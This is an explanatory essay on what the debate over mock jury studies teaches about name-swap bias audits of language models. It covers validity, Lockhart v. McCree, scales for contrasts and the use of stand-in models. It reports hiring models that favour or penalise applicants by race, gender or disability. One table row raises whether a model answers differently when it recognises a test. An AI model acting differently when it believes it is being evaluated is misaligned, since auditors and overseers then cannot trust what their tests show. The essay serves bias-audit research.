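# What the debate over mock jury research teaches about bias audits of language models

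## How mock jury studies and name-swap audits work

In a mock jury study, people who are not serving jurors judge a simulated case. The researcher changes one detail, such as the defendant's race, and checks whether the verdicts change. A name-swap audit applies much the same procedure to a language model. The auditor gives the model the same case with different names, chosen to suggest different groups, and compares the answers.

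Mock jury studies and name-swap audits usually start from a vignette, a short written description of a case or person on which the researcher asks for a decision. Both measure a contrast, the difference in outcome between two groups whose cases are otherwise the same. Critics have questioned mock jury studies for some fifty years, and researchers have tested several of their criticisms. Audits of language models are only a few years old, so the mock jury debate is a good place to look for their possible flaws.

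### A mock jury study, step by step

Yamamoto and Maeder (2024) ran a typical mock jury study in *Juror decision-making and biracial targets*. They recruited 397 Canadians eligible for jury service through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped everyone who finished in under ten minutes, which left 326. Each participant read legal instructions on the charge, the burden of proof and reasonable doubt, then a 15-page fictional transcript in which a man on trial for murdering a police officer pleads self-defence. A colour photograph showed the defendant as Black, White or biracial. The researchers made the biracial portrait by merging the other two with morphing software. Participants then chose between guilty and not guilty. They spent about twenty minutes on the study and received $1.50.

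The researchers also varied the defence lawyer's closing speech. When the lawyer did not mention race, 16 of the 48 people who saw the White defendant voted to convict (33.3%), compared with 14 of the 37 who saw the Black defendant (37.8%). This difference of 4.5 percentage points is very small for groups of this size. A test across all three defendants gave a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if race made no difference, samples of this size would still show at least this much variation about 64% of the time.

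These studies randomly assign participants to different versions of a trial. Some participants are harsher than others, some distrust the police, and some barely pay attention, but random assignment spreads them roughly evenly across the versions, so researchers can attribute a large enough gap in verdicts to the detail they changed. Each participant sees only one version, partly because anyone who read the same trial twice with two different faces would guess what the study was testing. The results therefore compare the verdicts of different groups of people.

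Mock jury studies vary considerably in design. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) counted as a simulation any study that presents people with a trial and asks them, as if they were jurors, for a judgment such as guilt or damages. He found 113 in the first twenty years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. Students played the jurors in 65% of them, 55% presented the trial in writing, and only two used live actors. *Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) includes both a simple design and a more elaborate one. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary of a defamation case brought by a White or a Black plaintiff. In the second, 292 people heard a mock trial while looking at photographs of a White or Latinx plaintiff, and then deliberated in groups.

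*Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* used an even more elaborate design. Researchers assigned 822 jury-eligible adults, none of them students, to 144 juries that watched an audio-visual trial and deliberated to a verdict. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the juries convicted Black defendants less often than White ones.

### Why researchers simulate at all

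The law mostly forbids the obvious alternative to mock juries, which is watching real ones. In the United States, a federal statute, *Recording, listening to, or observing proceedings of grand or petit juries*, makes it a crime to do any of those things while a federal jury deliberates or votes. In England and Wales, section 74 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it an offence to intentionally disclose what jurors said in deliberation or how they voted. Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, concludes that such obstacles make live criminal deliberation almost impossible to study.

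Even if researchers could observe jury deliberations, they could not assign a race to a real defendant. They can compare past verdicts for Black and White defendants, but the trials will also differ in the charges, the evidence and the quality of the lawyers, and statistical adjustment cannot reliably remove differences that the court files don't record. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, give these confounding differences and selective records as reasons researchers resort to simulation. Courts have occasionally allowed experiments in real trials, but only on procedure. Bornstein cites work by Heuer and Penrod, who varied whether jurors could take notes or ask questions.

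Mock jury studies allow a clean comparison but are less realistic than actual trials. Bornstein and McCabe describe the typical participant as a student who fills in a questionnaire about hypothetical parties for course credit and never deliberates with anyone.

### A name-swap audit in small numbers

Suppose that a company wants a language model to screen job applications, and an auditor writes this prompt:

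> Applicant: Emily Walsh. Six years in office administration, the last two running payroll for forty staff. Certificate in bookkeeping. Out of work for eight months in 2023. The post asks for five years' experience. Should we invite this applicant to an interview? Answer yes or no.

The auditor sends it to the model, records the answer, and sends it again with "Lakisha Washington" in place of "Emily Walsh" and every other word unchanged. One pair of answers proves little, so the auditor repeats the procedure with twenty different résumés. Imagine these results:

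| | Yes to Lakisha | No to Lakisha | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes to Emily** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **No to Emily** | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Emily gets an interview 12 times out of 20 (60%) and Lakisha 9 times out of 20 (45%), a contrast of 15 percentage points in Emily's favour.

The name made no difference on fifteen of the twenty résumés, so the fifteen-point gap comes entirely from the other five, which split four to one. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, three times in eight. These results alone are not enough evidence for an auditor to conclude that the model is biased.

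Real audits therefore use thousands of pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés. It defined its "callback gap" as above, as the percentage of yes answers for White names minus the percentage for Black names. With that many pairs, a gap of one percentage point means that pairs in which only the White applicant got a yes outnumber pairs in which only the Black applicant did by about 240.

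### From newspaper advertisements to language models

Researchers used name swaps before language models existed. The best-known example is a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* built on British studies going back to 1970. Earlier American researchers had sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, to real job interviews. Paper applications avoid two problems with that method. Two actors never differ in race alone, and because these actors knew what the study was about, they could produce a gap by behaving differently in front of the employer.

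Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one of each pair and a White-sounding name to the other. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points.

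The pattern can't be seen in a single employer's responses. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a callback; 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% the African-American ones. A stronger résumé also helped White applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, compared with 6.2% to 6.7% for applicants with African-American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their measure was crude, since it recorded callbacks rather than job offers or wages.

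Nineteen years later, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They wrote that the gold standard would be to study models in particular real applications. That is slow and expensive, and many of the applications did not yet exist, so they used hypothetical decisions. A language model drafted the scenarios, and the researchers discarded the faulty ones. The remaining 70 covered decisions ranging from granting a visa to approving a mortgage. One describes a 30-year-old accountant with glowing references and limited experience, and asks whether the firm should make her an offer. Every scenario fits in a paragraph and ends in a yes-or-no question, and the researchers meant yes to be the good outcome for the person described.

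"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" used two versions of its prompts to vary the person's identity. One version stated age, race and gender outright. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial categories across 70 scenarios gave 9,450 prompts. The other version stated the age and used a name to suggest race and gender, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done.

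A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Tamkin and colleagues could read off the probability of "yes" for each prompt instead of counting answers. They divided it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get *p*, then converted *p* to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Their discrimination score is the average difference in log odds from a baseline person, a 60-year-old White man. If the baseline person has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of +1 means a 73% chance for the other group. Log odds make differences near 0% and 100% easier to see. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the chance of a no.

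The tested model, Claude 2.0, favoured women, non-binary people and non-White people over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were much smaller when only a name conveyed race. Newer models have long since replaced Claude 2.0, but many later studies have followed the same design. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) points out that these studies disagree even about which group models favour.

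*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reused the 70 scenarios but discarded five. In two of those five, "yes" is plainly the bad outcome, because one asks whether to block a caller's future calls and the other asks whether to suspend someone's account permanently. A model that said yes more often to one group in those two scenarios would be treating that group worse but would be scored as favouring it. Two scenarios are too few to reverse the average results, but this mistake is easy to make when a model writes the test cases, and human raters saw only 29 of the 70.

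A more important difference between the 2001 field experiment and the audit of Claude 2.0 is that the employers in the experiment had real vacancies to fill and believed the applicants were real. The accountant case in the audit involves no real firm or vacancy. The audit took its name swap from the field experiment, but its setting is that of a mock jury: a made-up case, a short text and a decision with no real consequences. The debate over mock juries is therefore relevant to the audit.

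Some later audits use more realistic materials. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started from the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including their résumés and transcripts of their recorded interviews. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked models to rate the candidates, though no school would use the ratings. To check that the names conveyed the intended identities, they also asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched more than 90% of the time.

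### What corresponds to what, and where the likeness ends

| Part of the method | Mock jury study | Name-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Juror | Model |
| What the decider gets | Trial summary or transcript | Prompt |
| What the researcher changes | Defendant's race, by photograph or description | Applicant's name |
| What the researcher records | Verdict | Output: yes or no, a rating, a probability |
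| Where the final decision falls in real life | The jury, after deliberation | The organisation's decision process, including any human review |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. One mock juror's vote is not a jury's verdict. Similarly, a model's "yes" may be only the first step in a process that a recruiter finishes.

The likeness is weakest in the first row. A student in a mock jury stands in for a real juror, but an auditor can test the very version of a model that an employer uses, and can test it repeatedly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models judge start-up founders, submitted each of 216 combinations of name, gender, origin and education to the model 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run. A juror would remember the case from one reading to the next. If a model keeps no memory between calls, it can judge the same résumé under the names Emily and Lakisha without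 the first judgment affecting the second. An audit can therefore compare one decider's responses to different versions, which a mock jury study cannot do if each person sees only one.

A mock jury study with three hundred jurors samples three hundred decision-makers, but an audit that collects three hundred answers from one model samples only one. Rerunning the prompts lets the auditor estimate more precisely how that model treats them, but doesn't show how another model would.

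Auditors cannot always test the exact model version that an organisation uses. If the organisation uses a model through a provider's online service, the provider may change the model, and the old audit will not cover the new version. The organisation also uses the model as part of a deployed system, which includes the instructions, settings, documents and later steps around it. An auditor who tests the right version with their own one-paragraph prompt is like a researcher who recruits the right jurors but shows them the wrong trial.

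Critics of mock jury studies mainly object that they use the wrong people, give them too little detail and ask for decisions that have no consequences. American courts have at times discounted the research as unrealistic. The first objection looks weaker for audits of language models when an auditor can test the same model that makes the real decisions. But a one-paragraph description may be as inadequate for a model as for a student, and only evidence can settle whether a model decides differently when the decision is pretend.

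## When lack of realism makes a conclusion wrong

### Lockhart v. McCree

The best-known judicial attack on mock jury research appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). Arkansas tried Ardia McCree for the 1978 murder of a shop owner during a robbery. The judge first removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty, a practice called death qualification. The jury convicted McCree but rejected the death penalty, and he received life without parole.

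McCree argued that death qualification, the removal of prospective jurors who would never vote for a death sentence, had given him a jury unusually ready to convict. If those people are also slower to find a defendant guilty, removing them helps the prosecution. He offered some 15 studies as evidence. A federal district court accepted them, and an appeals court agreed.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, was much less impressed. Eight of the studies dealt only with general attitudes to the death penalty and criminal justice, and one with the effect of questioning jurors about their views. Six tried to measure how the exclusions affected findings of guilt, but the Court had seen three of those in 1968 and called them "too tentative and fragmentary". The three newer studies were a national poll of 2,068 adults, a study of 211 employees of one company in New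 York, and an experiment with 288 Californians eligible for jury service.

The majority objected that none of these people were sworn jurors deciding the fate of an actual defendant. Two of the three newer studies involved no deliberation, and none could predict how much the presence of an excluded juror would have changed a jury's verdict.

The majority's main objection concerned "nullifiers", people so opposed to the death penalty that they could not judge guilt fairly in a capital case. McCree conceded that the state could exclude them. Only one of the six studies tried to separate nullifiers from the other excluded jurors, and there they made up about 37% of the excluded group.

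Despite these criticisms, the majority assumed that the studies were valid and that death qualification produces juries somewhat more prone to convict. It still ruled against McCree. It reasoned that the Constitution requires the pool of potential jurors, but not each jury, to be a fair cross-section of the community, and that a jury is impartial if its members will conscientiously apply the law. The case is therefore a poor precedent for the idea that mock jury research proves nothing.

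Justice Marshall dissented, joined by two colleagues. He wrote that simulation was "the only available means of proving their case" for defendants like McCree until a state let two separate juries decide the same capital case. He relied most on the agreement among studies that had used different people and methods. The study that separated out the nullifiers had results in the same direction as those that had not. He also cited research showing that jurors' preferences before deliberation predict fairly well how they vote when others disagree with them.

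Marshall's argument works well for flaws that only some of the studies had, but less well for flaws they shared. The three newer studies all lacked a real defendant, so their agreement cannot show whether a real defendant would have mattered.

### Four kinds of validity

The majority's objections concern several faults, which researchers classify by the kind of validity they threaten. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that measure how access to AI affects people, distinguishes internal, construct and external validity by the question each concerns. Discussing realism also requires a fourth kind, ecological validity.

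A study has internal validity if it shows that the detail the researcher changed caused the difference in outcomes. Records of real trials often leave the cause unclear. Juries seem to award higher damages against defendants with "deep pockets", but MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, attributed this apparent effect to other differences between corporations and individuals. Auditors can also attribute a difference to the wrong cause. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a raw difference of −0.32 seemed to show that rewording the instructions had reversed the contrast between racial groups. However, the applications under Black names had already scored lower with the original wording (an average of 2.96, against 3.39). When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to −0.01.

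Construct validity is how well a measure or manipulation captures what researchers say it captures. It was a problem in *Lockhart* because McCree's claim was about people who oppose the death penalty but can still judge guilt fairly, while most of the studies measured a broader group that included nullifiers. Bias audits can have the same problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a set of paired texts that earlier auditors had used to compare how models treat African American English and "standard" English. The instructions for producing the pairs also changed the vocabulary and formality, so a model that responds differently to the two versions may be reacting to formality rather than dialect.

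A finding has external validity if it also holds for other people, systems, materials and settings. The majority in *Lockhart* doubted that results from pollsters' respondents and company employees would hold for sworn jurors. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* acknowledges a similar limit. Its audit sent 40,726 requests, but to only five models, so its pooled estimates describe those five and not models in general.

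Ecological validity is how closely a study's materials, task and setting match the situation to which its conclusion is applied. A jury study without deliberation has low ecological validity. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says the same of many bias tests of language models, because they force models to fill in templates or answer political questionnaires, which is not how people use them.

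People often confuse ecological validity, which is how realistic a study is, with external validity, which is whether its findings hold elsewhere. Readers can judge much of a study's realism from its methods section, but they can't determine from that section whether the findings hold elsewhere. A crude vignette may produce the same contrast as a real trial, and a very realistic audit of one employer's screening system may reveal little about another's. A critic who shows that a study is unrealistic therefore still needs to argue that its finding does not hold in reality.

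### The step that critics skip

Written out in full, the critic's argument is:

1. The study differs from real decisions in some feature.
2. That feature affects decisions.
3. It affects them differently for the two groups, and so changes the contrast.
4. The study's conclusion about the contrast is therefore wrong for real decisions.

Evidence that a feature affects decisions shows only a main effect of realism, which is a change in the overall level of decisions. If the study's conclusion is about a difference between groups, the critic must also show an interaction, which means that realism changes that difference. Bornstein and McCabe note that several commentators consider interactions the more serious problem. Bornstein makes the same distinction about student jurors. Researchers need to know whether students are harsher or more lenient overall, and whether being a student changes the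 effects of the study's other variables.

Critics of mock jury research often don't examine whether realism changes the difference between conditions. In *Logic of Simulation in Jury Research*, Bermant, McGuire and colleagues (1974) argued that mock juries may be a poor foundation for understanding real ones. They showed that making a simulated trial more realistic can systematically change jurors' responses, and that even in their most realistic version, the most common verdict differed from the one in the actual trial. These findings are a good reason not to predict verdicts from simulations, but they have no direct bearing on whether a defendant's race, for example, would matter more or less in a real courtroom.

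Judges sometimes discount a study because it was unrealistic. Bornstein and McCabe quote a Missouri Supreme Court decision, *State v. Deck*, which discounted a study showing that people poorly understood the instructions given to jurors in death penalty cases. The court objected that participants had worked from hypothetical facts, had not heard witnesses or seen physical evidence, and had not deliberated with eleven other jurors. Deliberation might well help, since one juror can explain an instruction to another, but watching a witness seems unlikely to make a legal instruction easier to understand.

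The same test applies to *Lockhart*. If an oath and a real defendant made both kinds of juror more reluctant to convict by the same amount, the gap McCree relied on would remain. The missing oath undermines his evidence only if taking it would narrow the gap, perhaps because opponents of the death penalty put their scruples aside once sworn in. That is possible, but the majority cited no data on it. The nullifier objection doesn't depend on this assumption, because even a perfectly realistic study would mislead if it counted people whom the state may lawfully exclude.

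### A worked example with callback rates

Suppose that an auditor gives a model one-paragraph descriptions of job applicants, and the model recommends an interview for 60% of those with Black names and 60% of those with White names. The auditor concludes that names make no difference. A critic replies that the employer really gives the model full résumés and tells it that interview slots are scarce. The auditor repeats the test under those conditions. Here are two possible results:

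| | Black names | White names | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph prompt | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Realistic prompt, result A | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Realistic prompt, result B | 30% | 36% | 6 points |

Callback rates fell sharply in both cases, so the critic was right that realism matters. The auditor's conclusion still holds with result A, but result B shows that it was wrong and that the short prompt had hidden a disparity.

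The size of the overall drop doesn't show which result to expect. Realism could lower one group's callback rate from 60% to 57% and raise the other's from 60% to 63%, leaving the average at 60%. An auditor who compared only the averages would see no effect of realism.

Interactions are also harder to detect than contrasts. Suppose an audit tests each prompt on 500 separate applicants per group. In result B, the six-point contrast has a standard error, a measure of its random uncertainty, of about 3 points, so it is just about detectable at two standard errors. But the change in the contrast between prompts combines the uncertainty of both tests. Its standard error is about 4.3 points, so a six-point change is only 1.4 standard errors. A small study that reports "no significant interaction with realism" may have missed a large one. Auditors can reduce this problem fairly easily by running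 the same résumés under every name and both prompts.

### How often does realism change the contrast?

MacCoun is fairly optimistic about mock juries. He notes that a factor could have a stronger effect in either mock or real trials, affect only one of them, or have opposite effects in the two. He finds it easy to see how realism could change the size of an effect. But he reviewed psychological theories of motivation, stress and accountability, and found none that clearly predicts that real jurors reason in a qualitatively different way.

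Even if MacCoun is right, his argument gives auditors limited reassurance, because an employer may care a great deal whether a gap is one point or six, even when its direction stays the same. The argument also rests on theories about people, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for language models.

There is some evidence that results on artificial bias tests do not carry over to realistic use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three artificial tests of gender and occupation bias with three tests closer to real use, in which seven models wrote bedtime stories, user personas and English-learning exercises. Choosing the least biased model on the artificial tests identified the best model on the realistic ones no more often than picking at random would have. Seven models is a small sample, however, and writing a story is a different task from screening an applicant.

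Defenders of simulation have not generally claimed that realism never matters. Bornstein quotes the psychologists Robert Bray and Norbert Kerr, who in 1979 called for careful studies to explore the "range of actors, behaviors, and contexts" over which simulation results hold. On this view, an unrealistic study can be informative, but researchers have to find out how far its results extend and qualify them until then. Bornstein and McCabe mention one such check, an experiment in which the effect of pretrial publicity did not appear to depend on the simulated trial's length and complexity.

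Realistic experiments are also more expensive. MacCoun estimates that a junior researcher could run three or four simple experiments for the price of one with videotaped trials, volunteers from the jury pool and deliberation in a courthouse. Studies of real verdicts also have weaknesses, as the "deep pockets" example shows, so he recommends combining several imperfect methods.

### The answer depends on the scale

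Whether realism changes a contrast can depend on how the auditor measures the contrast. Suppose a short prompt produces callback rates of 50% for Black names and 55% for White names. The odds of a callback are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, so they are 1 for Black names (0.50 / 0.50) and 1.22 for White names (0.55 / 0.45), which gives an odds ratio of 1.22.

Now suppose the employer has few vacancies and calls back only 5% of applicants with Black names. If the odds ratio stays the same, the odds of a callback for applicants with White names are 1.22 × (0.05 / 0.95), or 0.064, which is a callback rate of about 6%.

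| | Short prompt | Few vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Black names | 50% | 5% |
| White names | 55% | 6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5 | 1 |
| White rate divided by Black rate | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Odds ratio | 1.22 | 1.22 |

In percentage points, the contrast has shrunk by four-fifths. As a ratio of callback rates, it has grown. On the odds scale, which underlies the log-odds score that Tamkin and colleagues used for Claude 2.0, nothing has changed. All three descriptions are correct. (The problem does not arise when the two groups have equal rates, because a contrast of zero is zero on every scale.)

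The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many people lose a callback. Out of every 1,000 applicants with Black names, about 50 lose one because of the disparity in the first setting, and about 10 do in the second. The ratio may be better for comparing an individual applicant's chances. The odds ratio is useful for comparing a model's behaviour across tasks with very different selection rates, but by itself it does not show how many people are affected.

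This matters when comparing audits with field experiments, because audits often have much higher selection rates. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of only 3.2 percentage points among real employers, but because callbacks were rare, the odds ratio was about 1.55. In an audit where the less favoured group got a yes half the time, the same odds ratio would produce rates of 50% and 61%. A gap of 3.2 points around 50% would therefore indicate a much weaker preference than those employers showed.

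Converting a gap to a different shortlisting rate can also shrink it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports a callback gap of −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2, when models shortlisted 56% of applicants. If the odds ratio stayed the same for an employer that shortlisted only 5%, even the half-point gap at the edge of that interval would shrink to about a tenth of a point, but that assumption would need to be tested. Auditors can publish the rates for both groups so that readers can calculate all three measures.

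### How much realism a claim needs

Koehler and Meixner (2014), in *Jury Simulation Goals*, argue that the realism a study needs depends on whether it aims to develop theory, describe how juries perform, or improve the jury process. In their view, researchers developing basic theory should put internal validity first, but those who want to describe real juries or persuade policymakers to make changes also need external and ecological validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI evaluation and adopts a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that judges evidence against the specific claim it is meant to support.

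Three claims that people might make after a name-swap audit need very different evidence.

"This model can discriminate" is closest to a theoretical claim. One contrast is enough to support it, if only the names differed and the auditor has ruled out chance. The objection that nobody would use such a short prompt doesn't refute it, because the claim is only that the behaviour exists under some conditions. That also makes the claim weak, since the behaviour might never appear in any employer's software.

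"This product discriminates" is a claim about a deployed system, so the auditor must test the whole system on a realistic mix of applicants. Evidence from the model's developer is not enough. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a provider (the company that supplies an AI system) cannot show through evidence of general capability whether the workflow of a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) preserves the conditions of the original test, so the deployer must justify the local use.

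The conclusion "This product is fair" is the hardest to support, because it requires showing that bias is absent. An audit that finds no contrast may have been too small to detect one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but the lending and medical triage data were not. Its authors say that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

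A name swap also can't test every aspect of fairness. A hiring tool that rejects everyone with an employment gap treats Emily and Lakisha identically when their résumés are identical. But if gaps are more common in one group, the tool may reject many more applicants from that group, and no number of name swaps would reveal this. Evaluators would call this a problem of content validity, meaning that the test leaves out relevant parts of what it is supposed to assess. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns against averaging away such omissions, because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

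### Diamond's six weaknesses

It would help to know in advance which unrealistic features change contrasts and which only change overall levels. Diamond (1997), in *Illuminations and Shadows from Jury Simulations*, observed that jury researchers had neither the theories nor the data to predict when elaborate and expensive designs were crucial. She considered simulations a clear improvement on informal speculation about juries, and thought that courts were generally sceptical about how much weight to give them rather than hostile. She also identified six common features that might make their conclusions less valid. Each has a counterpart in audits of language models:

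| Weakness of jury simulations | Question for a name-swap audit |
|---|---|
| Inadequate sampling | Did the auditor test the model version that the organisation uses? |
| Inadequate trial simulations | Does the prompt contain what the model would see in real use? |
| Lack of jury deliberation | What happens between the model's answer and the final decision? |
| Inappropriate dependent variables | Does the audit record the decision itself, or a rating or ranking in its place? |
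| Lack of corroborating field data | Has anyone compared the results with real decisions? |
| Decisions based on role-playing | Does the model answer differently when nothing depends on the answer, or when it recognises a test? |

A mock juror can see the defendant's race in a photograph, but a model in a name-swap audit usually has to infer race from a name, which may also suggest other things.

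## Who decides: student jurors and the model under test

Students are convenient participants, but they rarely serve on juries, and they tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal than the people who do. In Bornstein's count, 65% of simulations overall used student jurors. On his trend line, that share rose by about five percentage points every two years, although critics objected to using students throughout the period.

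### Do students reach different verdicts?

Bornstein found 26 published studies that compared students with other adults. Several used a cheap method devised by the psychologist Norman Finkel and his colleagues, who asked students to recruit people over 21 and gave both groups the same booklet of cases. In one of these experiments, on the insanity defence, the students averaged 20 years old and the other adults 45, and the two groups' verdicts did not differ.

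Overall verdicts or awards differed in only five of the 26 studies. In three of those five, students were more lenient towards a criminal defendant. In a fourth, about illegal searches, they awarded more compensation but not more punitive damages. In the fifth, they were harsher in one of three cases, where they accepted a claim of self-defence less often.

Interactions matter more for findings about a contrast, and Bornstein found them in only two of the 26 studies. In one, experienced jurors paid more attention than students to whether an eyewitness had looked through mugshots and whether a weapon had been present, but the two groups responded alike to eight other features of the eyewitness evidence. In the other, his own experiment about a faulty product, minority adults from the community found the company liable more often than White adults did, while minority and White students did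 not differ.

Some of the 24 studies that found no interaction may have been too small to detect one. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically, partly solves this problem. Bornstein, Golding and colleagues published one in 2017, covering 53 studies and 17,716 participants. According to the summary in *Moving Forward as an Organization and as a Field* (2017), a newsletter of the American Psychology-Law Society, students and non-students did not differ on guilty verdicts or damage awards. They differed slightly on sentences and on judgments of liability. Researchers still cite this result when they recruit students, as the Canadian study *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* does.

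Because these pooled results mostly concern levels, they are good evidence that a student sample gives about the right conviction rate, but weaker evidence that it gives the right difference between experimental conditions.

*Reality check* (McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman, 2010) found larger differences. In the study, 138 students and 240 more representative jurors considered a mock hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender under civil law. The representative jurors were more punitive and more persuaded by a clinical expert, and their decisions showed a larger gender effect. The last two differences are interactions, so testing only students would have underestimated both effects.

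A year later, McCabe and Krauss (2011) reported in *The Effect of Acknowledging Mock Jurors' Feelings on Affective and Cognitive Biases* that 130 undergraduates became more lenient when the offender's lawyer acknowledged their feelings and urged them to weigh the evidence carefully. A second experiment with 300 more representative participants did not reproduce the effect. Both papers used the same unusual kind of hearing, in which jurors must weigh expert predictions about a frightening person, so students may be better stand-ins for other jurors in an ordinary robbery trial.

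In a study of race, the racial mix of the sample may matter more than whether the participants are students. Bornstein describes a simulated rape case in which White participants judged a Black defendant more culpable than a White one, while Black participants did the reverse. AP-LS cites two meta-analyses that also found that people tend to be more lenient towards defendants of their own race. Suppose that White jurors convict Black defendants 10 percentage points more often than White defendants, and Black jurors convict them 10 points less often. A sample that is 90% White will show an 8-point contrast against Black defendants, and a sample that is half White and half Black will show none, whether or not the participants are students.

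### When the auditor tests a stand-in

The complaint about using students as jurors does not apply if the auditor tests the deployed system itself. Most published audits, however, test a model through its developer's general interface, with the auditor's own prompt. The model then stands in for the deployed system, as a student stands in for a juror, and the auditor needs evidence that it behaves like that system.

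An older version of a model can be a very poor stand-in for a newer one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan compared fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and its GPT-5.4-mini (2026) by 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gender gap also shrank between Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points, and its successor Claude Haiku 4.5, which favoured them by 0.41.

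Gao, Jiang and Yan describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the comparison, so we can conclude that one old model differs from thirteen newer ones, but not that models of its generation generally favoured White applicants. It also called back an unusually high share of applicants, 91%. Its preference was the strongest of the fourteen when measured by odds ratio, at about 1.3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the largest gap in percentage points, 3.01 in favour of Black names, but it called back 42% of applicants and its odds ratio was only about 1.13.

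The larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months after the 8B model, had a gap of just 0.16 points. An auditor who saves money by testing a developer's small model may therefore misjudge its large one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening on several AI platforms, also found differences between systems and concluded that bias depends on the system and the context. It cites an earlier audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred White-associated names in 85% of tests, roughly the opposite of what Gao, Jiang and Yan found in newer models.

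Researchers sometimes study a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten base models with the assistants built from them. The candidate profiles stated race, gender and disability outright. The further training multiplied the advantage for women and for Black candidates about fivefold on a log scale, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times. Converted into hiring rates, their estimates come to roughly this:

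| Hiring rate compared with | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 2% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 3% lower | 8% lower |

The base models look fairer, but qualifications also had almost no effect on their decisions. Further training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. A base model is like a mock juror who has not read the transcript. The defendant's race hardly affects that juror's verdict because hardly anything in the case does. A small contrast in the base model is therefore no evidence that the contrast will be small in the finished assistant.

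Less is known about how leaving out a product's own instructions affects an audit. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, rewording the instructions barely changed the contrast. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés written for Singapore and found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models. So an instruction that is harmless with one model may be harmful with another. The study concludes that models differ enough that each deployment needs its own audit.

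Stand-ins can still be useful. Bornstein repeats Diamond's advice that jury researchers start with easy methods, such as students and short written trials, and then repeat the study with more realistic jurors and materials. An auditor can likewise use a cheap model and a generic prompt to look for problems, and then rerun the important comparisons on the deployed system.

### Reasoning and temperature

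Even if an audit tests the same model version an employer uses, different settings can make the tested model only a stand-in for the employer's. One such setting is reasoning, also called thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan asked every model for a single word and switched reasoning off for the GPT-5 family, though an employer might well leave it on.

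Studies disagree about what reasoning does to bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared answers to paired cases with thinking on and off. Thinking changed matching answers within a pair into different ones about five times as often as it did the reverse. In one example, Qwen3-32B treated both people alike without thinking but differently with it, and its written reasoning contained gendered assumptions.

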